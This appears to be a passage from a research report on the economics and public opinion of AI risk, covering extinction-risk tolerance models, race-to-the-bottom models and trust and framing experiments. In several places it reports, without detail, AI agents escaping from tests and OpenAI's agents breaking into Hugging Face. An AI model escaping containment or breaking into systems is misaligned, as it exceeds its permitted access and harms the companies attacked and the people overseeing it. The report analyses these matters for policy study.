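A capability gain that cures diseases could justify much more risk than one that only makes people richer. If AI brought 10% growth and also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, society should accept a 29% risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way an extra car does for someone who already owns three, and in the model, a death from cancer counts the same as a death from rogue AI.

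Counting all deaths alike is also the argument's weakest point. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, but admits that many would find the first much worse and so would set lower limits on acceptable risk. He also leaves out the option of reducing the risk first, though he cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that society may do better to delay a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible.

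### What a planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would tolerate, and what the planner would pay to remove it. In their model, the economy grows 1.75% a year if AI is not in control. Giving AI control could raise growth to 30%, but an AI whose goals conflict with human welfare might wipe out humanity at once. With a utility curvature of 1.5 and a 3% yearly discount on future welfare, the planner accepts AI control only if the extinction risk is below 0.28%.

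Even under log utility, which favours risk-taking, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up about 25% to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1% risk that a previously friendly AI causes extinction 50 years later.

These sacrifices are smaller than they look, because consumption growing by 30% a year recovers from an 87.5% cut in about seven years. But people alive at the start would have to live on an eighth of their present consumption, and the trade would be terrible if the growth never came.

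The 0.28% limit depends on the assumed value of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at bare subsistence, and the figures in their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a utility curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 that Jones uses. Using 6 instead raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Willingness to pay under log utility changes less, falling from 87.5% to about 80%.

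The world probably spends far too little on AI safety research, as Growiec and Prettner conclude, but their model assumes that spending can guarantee safety, and no such guarantee is available. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones accounts for how effective the spending is. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations were given no weight.

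### Who gains and who pays

A company weighs gains and losses differently from a planner acting for society. If a company worth $50 billion can earn $2 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, the expected result for society is 2 − 5 = −$3 billion. The shareholders can lose only their $50 billion, so their expected result is 2 − 0.5 = +$1.5 billion. Economists call the harm that falls on others an *external cost*. Courts can make the company pay for some of it, but they can't collect more than the company has.

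This argument works best for large accidents that leave the developer's staff and shareholders alive. If people lost control of AI, the developer would suffer along with everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that, for this reason, self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. But self-interest may not be enough. In the model presented in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies in a large enough market race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

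Competition also changes the value of waiting. In the earlier example, waiting a year was worth 72 points and releasing at once was worth 40. If a rival would take the whole market during that year, waiting is worth nothing to the company, so it releases at once. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses such a race to explain why the United States and China are increasing their AI investment when under standard theory they would wait for the uncertainty to clear.

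Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two incentives. In the paper's model, three companies race from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all three, but each counts only the damage to itself. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and run a 4% risk. Removing the contest for first place while each company still counts only its own damage closes over 90% of this gap in risk. But the contest's share of the gap depends on which incentive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

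The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusts the strength of competition until the companies in the model choose to go that fast. The model can therefore show how much a common rule might achieve if real companies raced at this speed, but not whether they do.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known account of how competition erodes caution, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

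A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures enmity. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost balance:

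s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

In this model, n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. If μ is at least en, the teams take every precaution, which is the maximum safety level of 1. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). This chance rises with more teams or more enmity, and falls as skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with e = 1.

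| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, while a team that knows nothing chooses a middling level of safety. When every team knows everything, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the runner-up improves and cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader becomes less cautious and the risk doubles to 80%, even though the leader's own technology hasn't changed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raises a similar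 worry that companies could learn from published test results that they are falling behind and be tempted to sacrifice safety.

More teams mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. In the table, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

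Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dispute the conclusion that more information makes a race more dangerous. Openness can also reduce the danger, because rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close but less when they learn that they are far apart. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which the smallest lead guarantees victory. But an AI company that releases its model a month late may still keep most of its customers, which gives it less reason to cut corners on safety.

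The race model also leaves out agreements, because each team chooses once and alone. According to Gan, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh found in 2026 that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace, presumably because they can't check on each other. Gan also considers companies that publish every capability finding immediately. These companies slow to the pace of the common rule, since none of them can get ahead. In practice, companies keep some research secret and publish the rest late, so their rivals may learn that they are behind without learning how to catch up.

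## Experiments on trust after an AI system fails or succeeds

A rational observer can lose far more trust after one AI agent escapes than they gain from one clean test. Researchers test whether real people react this way by controlling which news each participant hears. The best-known experiments concern nuclear plants, food and simple forecasting formulas. Their findings about people, some more than 30 years old, may not carry over to AI agents.

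### Forty-five pieces of news about a nuclear plant

In April 1992, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues showed people 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant, some good (the plant keeps good records) and some bad (its records are poor). Participants marked how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the archive record of the survey.

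Bad news about a plant changed trust more than good news did. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, called this *trust asymmetry*, meaning that trust is slow to build and quick to destroy. He published only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers, but the pattern holds when all the answers are included. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports that, on a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07, a ratio of about 1.5. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust the most. The good news that raised it the most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant.

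Slovic's explanation is *negativity bias*, a general tendency to notice bad information more than good and give it more weight. Psychologists have found it in attention, learning and judgements of other people, and some count loss aversion as another example.

The ratio of 1.5 is hard to interpret because most items have no opposite of equal size. For example, a drunk employee is not the reverse of a manager who lives near the plant. Participants also predicted their own reactions to invented news, which people may do badly. Finally, Slovic compared good and bad safety news, all of it about how well the managers run the plant. He did not ask whether cheaper electricity would make up for an accident, which would be closer to weighing a breach against a more capable model.

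### Why the kind of news matters

Much bad news is about a specific event, such as a leak or a lie, while good news about safety is usually vaguer. Slovic asked, for example, how many positive events a plant produces by running safely for a day.

White and Eiser (2005) tested this explanation in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. They sorted Slovic's 45 items into single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and general policies, such as careful selection and training of employees. They then wrote new items that separated the two categories more clearly and ran a second study, also on nuclear power. The table gives the average change in trust, ignoring its direction. The two studies used different scales, so only the ratios are comparable.

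| Study | Kind of news | Trust lost after bad news | Trust gained after good news | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data | Events | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's data | Policies | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New items | Events | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New items | Policies | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

The asymmetry is strong for events and nearly or entirely absent for policies. A developer that wants to raise trust might therefore do better to announce a rule limiting all its future releases than to publicise one successful test.

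Capability gains fit this pattern less well. The launch of GPT-6 Astra was as specific as any breach, with a date, a name and a list of scores. If a breach outweighs a launch, vagueness can't be the reason, though it may explain why a developer gains little trust from a year without escapes.

### Prior attitudes

Most people in these studies disliked nuclear power before they read anything. They may have reacted strongly to bad news because it confirmed what they already believed, which psychologists call *confirmatory bias*.

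In two surveys on the nuclear and food industries, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002, *New Information and Social Trust*) found that people who distrusted an industry at the start also trusted it less than others did after reading news about it, whether good or bad. People who distrusted the nuclear industry found bad news more informative than good news, and they also found bad news more informative than trusting people did.

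Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tried to separate negativity bias from the tendency to interpret news to fit existing views by asking 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect on average, but either bias could have caused this because British opinion leaned against the technology. When the researchers divided people by prior attitude, those with clear views in either direction interpreted the news to fit them. People in the middle still showed negativity bias, giving more weight to bad news.

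The tendency for bad news to affect trust more than good news can reverse. When White and Eiser showed people the same kinds of news about the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably than nuclear power, good policies raised trust more than bad policies lowered it. Eiser and White describe a similar contrast between food additives, in which bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked them, while good news about added vitamins tended to have the larger effect.

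The most distrustful people in the surveys found bad news the most informative, whereas a simple Bayesian observer who had already concluded that the safeguards are poor would react less to another failure. These people might still be reasoning well if they suspect that companies invent or exaggerate good news, since they should then discount it.

With AI, the same breach could therefore produce an asymmetry in trust among critics but not among enthusiasts. An average over both groups would depend on how many of each a researcher recruited.

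### Mistakes that raise trust

A manager who judges whether a plant is dangerous can spot a real danger (a *hit*), overlook one (a *miss*), act on a danger that doesn't exist (a *false alarm*), or correctly see none (an *all clear*). Eiser and White wanted to know whether people distinguish between these outcomes when they decide whom to trust. They presented eight events at a nuclear plant, covering each outcome once with managers who were open about it and once with managers who weren't.

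Participants rewarded caution and openness more than accuracy. On a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose by 0.22 on average when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. It rose by 0.37 after hits and false alarms, and fell by about 1 after misses and all clears. (The paper gives 1.96 for this fall, but its other averages imply 0.96.) The difference in trust between correct and incorrect decisions was not statistically significant.

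Trust rose when managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. The biggest surprise was that it rose more after this open false alarm than after an open response to a real danger. Trust fell heavily when managers missed a danger and concealed it, but much less when they admitted having ignored corrosion that led to a toxic leak.

By analogy, OpenAI might have gained trust by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra even if the model had later turned out to be harmless. But the study covers only one decision at a time, and Eiser and White expect people to stop tolerating false alarms after several in a row. They also doubt that the result extends to every kind of risk. For example, people may not forgive a police officer who shoots an innocent suspect.

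In an experimental survey of 393 student nurses, Conchie and Burns, in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, found that open communication about risks at work raised trust in the people managing those risks, but a lack of openness lowered it by more. An AI developer can therefore lose more trust through secrecy than it would gain through the same amount of openness.

### Watching an algorithm err

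*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied one possible cause, seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Their five studies had 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants.

In the first study, people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were, another saw 15 predictions by a statistical model, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

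The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. The same happened when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where humans made nearly twice as much error as the model, and when people chose between the model and another participant. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better.

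The size of the effect, measured here by φ, varied a lot. φ runs from 0 (no link between seeing the model and rejecting it) to 1 (a perfect link). For people who saw both forecasters, compared with those who had not seen the model, φ calculated from the published statistics was 0.38 in the first study, 0.23 when the rival was another participant, and only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. In the smaller airline study, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance among people who had seen the model win.

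Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster with people who had seen only the one they were rating.

| Study | Confidence in model: not seen | Confidence in model: seen | Confidence in human: not seen | Confidence in human: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, self against model | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
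| Airlines, smaller study | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airlines, larger study | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, other person against model | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model fell further in every row, but it also started higher. In the larger airline study, people who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to rank 16.7 perfectly themselves. The actual figures were 6.0 and 2.2. People who had watched the model expected 15.2 from it, and people who had tried the task expected 8.4 from themselves, about half as many in each case. Part of the model's larger drop therefore reflects higher initial expectations rather than a special intolerance for machines.

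Disappointment only partly explains the effect. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that seeing the human err did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human.

The studies measure how people respond to an imperfect record. They have no group that saw only correct predictions, so they can't show whether one failure outweighs one success. The researchers suspect that people would embrace a nearly perfect algorithm, and point to the praise for the statistician Nate Silver after his model correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election.

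### The same advice under two labels

People do not start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice and varied only whether the label said it came from an algorithm or from people. They measured how far each participant moved towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

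If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so their weight on advice is 45%. Participants averaged 45% when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice: algorithm | Weight on advice: people | Effect size (d) |
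|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Ranks of pop songs | 215 | 37% | 21% | not given |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% | 0.44 |
| A man's weight, repeated | 154 | 50% | 35% | 0.44 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.4 is moderate. In the last experiment, another group could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

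These findings are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also chose the model more often than the human if they had not seen either perform. People seem to begin with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors, although Logg and colleagues cite work from 1999 in which people continued to favour a computer's advice after seeing it err. The preference also weakens when the alternative is a person's own judgement. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

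People may also return to a flawed algorithm even if its accuracy hasn't improved. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

None of these forecasting experiments used a language model, and people may be more or less forgiving of one than of a forecasting formula. An experimenter can check a formula's forecast against the truth a moment later, but chatbot users often don't learn that an answer was wrong. When they do, they can correct it and ask again, which is the kind of control that made people more willing to use an imperfect formula. Users have less control over an agent that works alone for hours, and the agent has more chances to fail unseen. A researcher repeating the 2015 experiment with agents would have to vary what people see of the errors and how far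 they can intervene, and ideally whether a failure comes before or after a success. The order could matter because a run of successes raises expectations, as the airline forecasts suggest, but also gives people more reason to dismiss a later failure as an exception.

### From one failure to the whole category

A person who loses trust in one system may lose trust in others that had nothing to do with the failure. Eiser and White saw this with human experts. When one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants trusted that doctor much less and doctors in general somewhat less.

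Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise from one person's failure to other people. They argue that this happens because people see AI systems as more similar to one another than humans are.

Such generalising can be sensible, because two copies of the same model share their flaws and rival developers often train their models in similar ways. An escape at OpenAI is therefore some evidence about containment at Anthropic. But a language model that writes code has little in common with a formula that allocates benefits, so a failure of one is almost no evidence about the other. The finding supports Anthropic's warning to investors that it could suffer for another company's accident.

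### How safe a self-driving car must be

Self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison because they do the same job as human drivers, and both can be judged by their crashes. Liu and colleagues asked people in 2019 how much traffic risk they would accept from self-driving cars and from human-driven ones. The answers implied that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

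That standard can rule out cars that would save lives. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year and self-driving cars, if everyone used them, would cause 400. The self-driving cars would prevent 600 deaths a year but fail the standard, because they would be only 2.5 times as safe.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) offer the explanation that most drivers believe they are safer than average, so they compare a self-driving car with an inflated idea of their own skill. This doesn't require any special fear of machines. A driver who thinks she has half the average risk of a crash will see a car with 70% of the average risk as 40% more dangerous than driving herself. She would be right to refuse it if she were right about her driving, but most drivers can't be much safer than a typical driver.

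By the same reasoning, a programmer who overrates their own code may demand too much of a coding agent. The explanation works less well for harms to other people, such as an agent breaking into a company's servers, because people don't judge those harms by comparing the agent's record with their own.

### Real accidents and real recoveries

Random assignment lets a researcher conclude that seeing a model's errors caused people to abandon it. But these experiments don't show how a country reacts to an accident that stays in the news for months, when people hear about it from friends, journalists and politicians who disagree about what it means.

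Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to an existing plant about 16 km away and to new plants anywhere in the country. But the shift was modest, smaller than the 1992 experiment might suggest, and people's attitudes before the accident still predicted their attitudes after it very well.

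Trust can also return faster than the asymmetry hypothesis implies. British newspapers and broadcasters ran a series of negative stories about biotechnology in the mid to late 1990s. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* tracks public trust in the people managing the risks, using the Eurobarometer, a regular European opinion survey. Trust fell between 1996 and 1999, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose sharply by 2002. Surveys three years apart can't identify which events caused either change, but such a large rise in three years is evidence that trust doesn't always return slowly.

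## Experiments on framing and on choices between safety and innovation

People can lose trust in a developer after a failure and still want its next model as soon as possible. Researchers therefore have to make them choose between safety and progress to find out which they put first. Other experiments give people different descriptions of AI and then compare their opinions.

### How a conjoint experiment works

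If a pollster asks people whether they want safe AI, most will say yes, and many will say yes to innovation too. A conjoint experiment avoids this by making people choose between whole packages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used one to compare proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, and a computer picked the value of each at random:

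- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

This makes eight possible proposals. Participants saw two different ones side by side, said which they preferred, and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this nine times, three times each for AI at work, in policing and in war. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the possible benefits and harms in that area.

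The main result is a *marginal mean*, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose:

marginal mean for safety = safety proposals chosen ÷ safety proposals shown

People had to choose one proposal from every pair, so the average proposal was chosen 50% of the time. The random draw spread the other features evenly. For example, safety proposals came from governments as often as from firms, so a preference for governments can't explain why safety proposals did well.

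The marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The other two features had gaps of only 2.9 points each, favouring governments over firms and international over national rules.

A gap of 12.5 points understates how often people preferred safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. Half of the proposals in those pairs win whatever people think about safety, which pulls the marginal mean towards 50%. One can remove this effect by dividing safety's lead over 50% (6.26 points) by the share of pairs in which the purposes differed:

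0.50 + 0.0626 ÷ 0.57 = 61%

When people had to choose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, they chose safety about 61% of the time. The result would be the same if 22% of people always chose safety and everyone else ignored the proposals' purpose, choosing safety half the time, so it doesn't show that 61% of people prefer safety.

### Where the preference is strong and where it is weak

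Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the two values of each feature. A minus sign means people preferred the other value, and † marks a gap that could easily be due to chance (p above 0.05).

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
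|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 † |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 † | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 † | 1.6 † | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 † | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The preference for safety hardly varied with the use of AI. It was 12.1 points at work, 11.8 in policing and 13.7 in war.

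The preference for safety narrowly missed statistical significance in both China (p = 0.072) and India, but the Chinese estimate is much more precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.7 points, so any average preference for safety there is small. The Indian interval reaches 6.2 points. Too few Indians with little education took part, so the survey company gave some respondents 17 times the average weight, which makes the estimate less certain. Without weights, both preferences are significant.

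Chinese respondents were also the most likely to agree that AI needs regulation, with an average of 5.6 out of 7, but they had little preference about whether it should promote safety or innovation. This may be because they were unusually optimistic about AI. Across the whole sample, people preferred safety more strongly if they considered AI risky or unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. Being politically left or right made little difference.

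The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among elites, meaning people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, than among people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, and they describe no adjustment for country. Part of the gap may therefore be due to nationality. The preference is weakest in India and China, and the elite group probably contains many people from both, since 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents counted as having a high income, compared with about 13% of Germans, Britons and Americans. Like Chinese respondents, elites also favoured government rules more strongly than others did.

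### A ranking without an exchange rate

The proposals did not say how much safety or innovation people would get. Someone who chose safety every time might accept a year's delay to prevent one serious breach, or might refuse to wait even a week. The experiment therefore shows which goal people rank higher, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

A conjoint experiment can estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another if the options state amounts of each. Suppose that each extra month of delay made people 2 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, and that halving the yearly risk of a serious breach made them 10 percentage points more likely to choose it. On average, they would accept up to five months of delay to halve the risk.

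The result doesn't show an asymmetric response either, because both kinds of proposal promised to strengthen something. Nobody had to give up safety they already had, so there was little for people to be loss averse about. Loss aversion also doesn't easily explain the difference between elites and others. In the American surveys by Chapman and colleagues, it was more common among educated people, so if it explained the difference, they should have preferred safety more.

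Asking about rules may also have led more people to choose safety. People who think that rules exist to prevent harm, and that companies will innovate without them, could choose safety here and still want the government to spend its research budget on faster AI. A forced choice can also turn a mild preference into a clear lead. On the seven-point scale, safety proposals scored only 0.22 points higher than innovation proposals, and people on average supported both.

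The survey took place seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Repeating it now with the same questions would show how much preferences have changed, but not whether the incidents caused the change.

### Good news and bad news about AI

Researchers use "framing" for two kinds of experiment. With an *equivalence frame*, everyone receives the same facts in different words, such as a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong or a 2% chance that something does. With an *emphasis frame*, people receive different facts, such as an article about AI's benefits or one about its dangers. Emphasis frames are closer to what people see in the news, but experiments that use them can't separate the effects of wording and information. The experiments below all use emphasis frames.

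A very short text has little effect on support for AI. In an experiment described in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 59% of people supported developing AI after reading a sentence saying it could bring social progress, compared with 55% after a sentence saying it could be a Pandora's box and 58% after neither. Pictures of menacing film robots did not change people's opinions.

Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment with mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described its risks in the same areas. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

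| Opinion | After the positive article | After the negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI's development | no clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |

The negative article moved opinion two to three times as far as the positive one, and only the negative article changed views on regulation. This looks like the asymmetry that Slovic found in trust. However, the two articles may not have been equally strong, even though they covered the same topics and were similar in length.

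Another problem is that the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The people who remained in the other two groups may therefore have been more careful readers with different views about AI. If they were 0.2 points more negative than the control group before reading, the true effects in the second row would be +0.44 and −0.47, and the asymmetry would almost disappear. The gap of 0.91 points between the two articles is more reliable, because the survey applied the same rule to both groups.

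### Existential risk and everyday harms

Critics argue that warnings about AI causing human extinction distract people from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and so benefit the companies responsible for those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three studies between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study.

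Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

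The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this.

| Rating | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
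| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The 0.42-point fall in the second study is the best evidence for the critics, but it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

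Ratings are a weak test of whether one kind of harm distracts people from another, because a person can give both a high score. Hoes and Gilardi show that worrying about one danger doesn't make people less worried about another, but debating one could still leave politicians less time for the other, since a parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for deepfakes.

Campaigners care more about which message makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This technique, called *maximum difference scaling*, stops people from rating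 everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy organisations, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday concerns. They suggest that existential risk messages did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives.

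The experiment didn't test any of these explanations. Its results are also only relative, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people, as the headlines about existential risk did. Three messages per theme are too few to judge a theme reliably. The mental health theme would have scored about average without one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Participants also only judged which messages would move them to sign a petition or contact a politician, and didn't have to do either.

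None of the six themes covers AI agents that escape from tests or break into other companies. Such an incident is more concrete than extinction but, for most people, more remote than losing a job. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to the setbacks of 2026.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

All these texts take a few minutes to read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what an audience believed at the start and end of a longer event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes and took questions.

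People chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both times did not change their answer.

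| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds the most, as expected if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Participants described their familiarity only after the event, so some who were impressed by it may have decided they had known little before.

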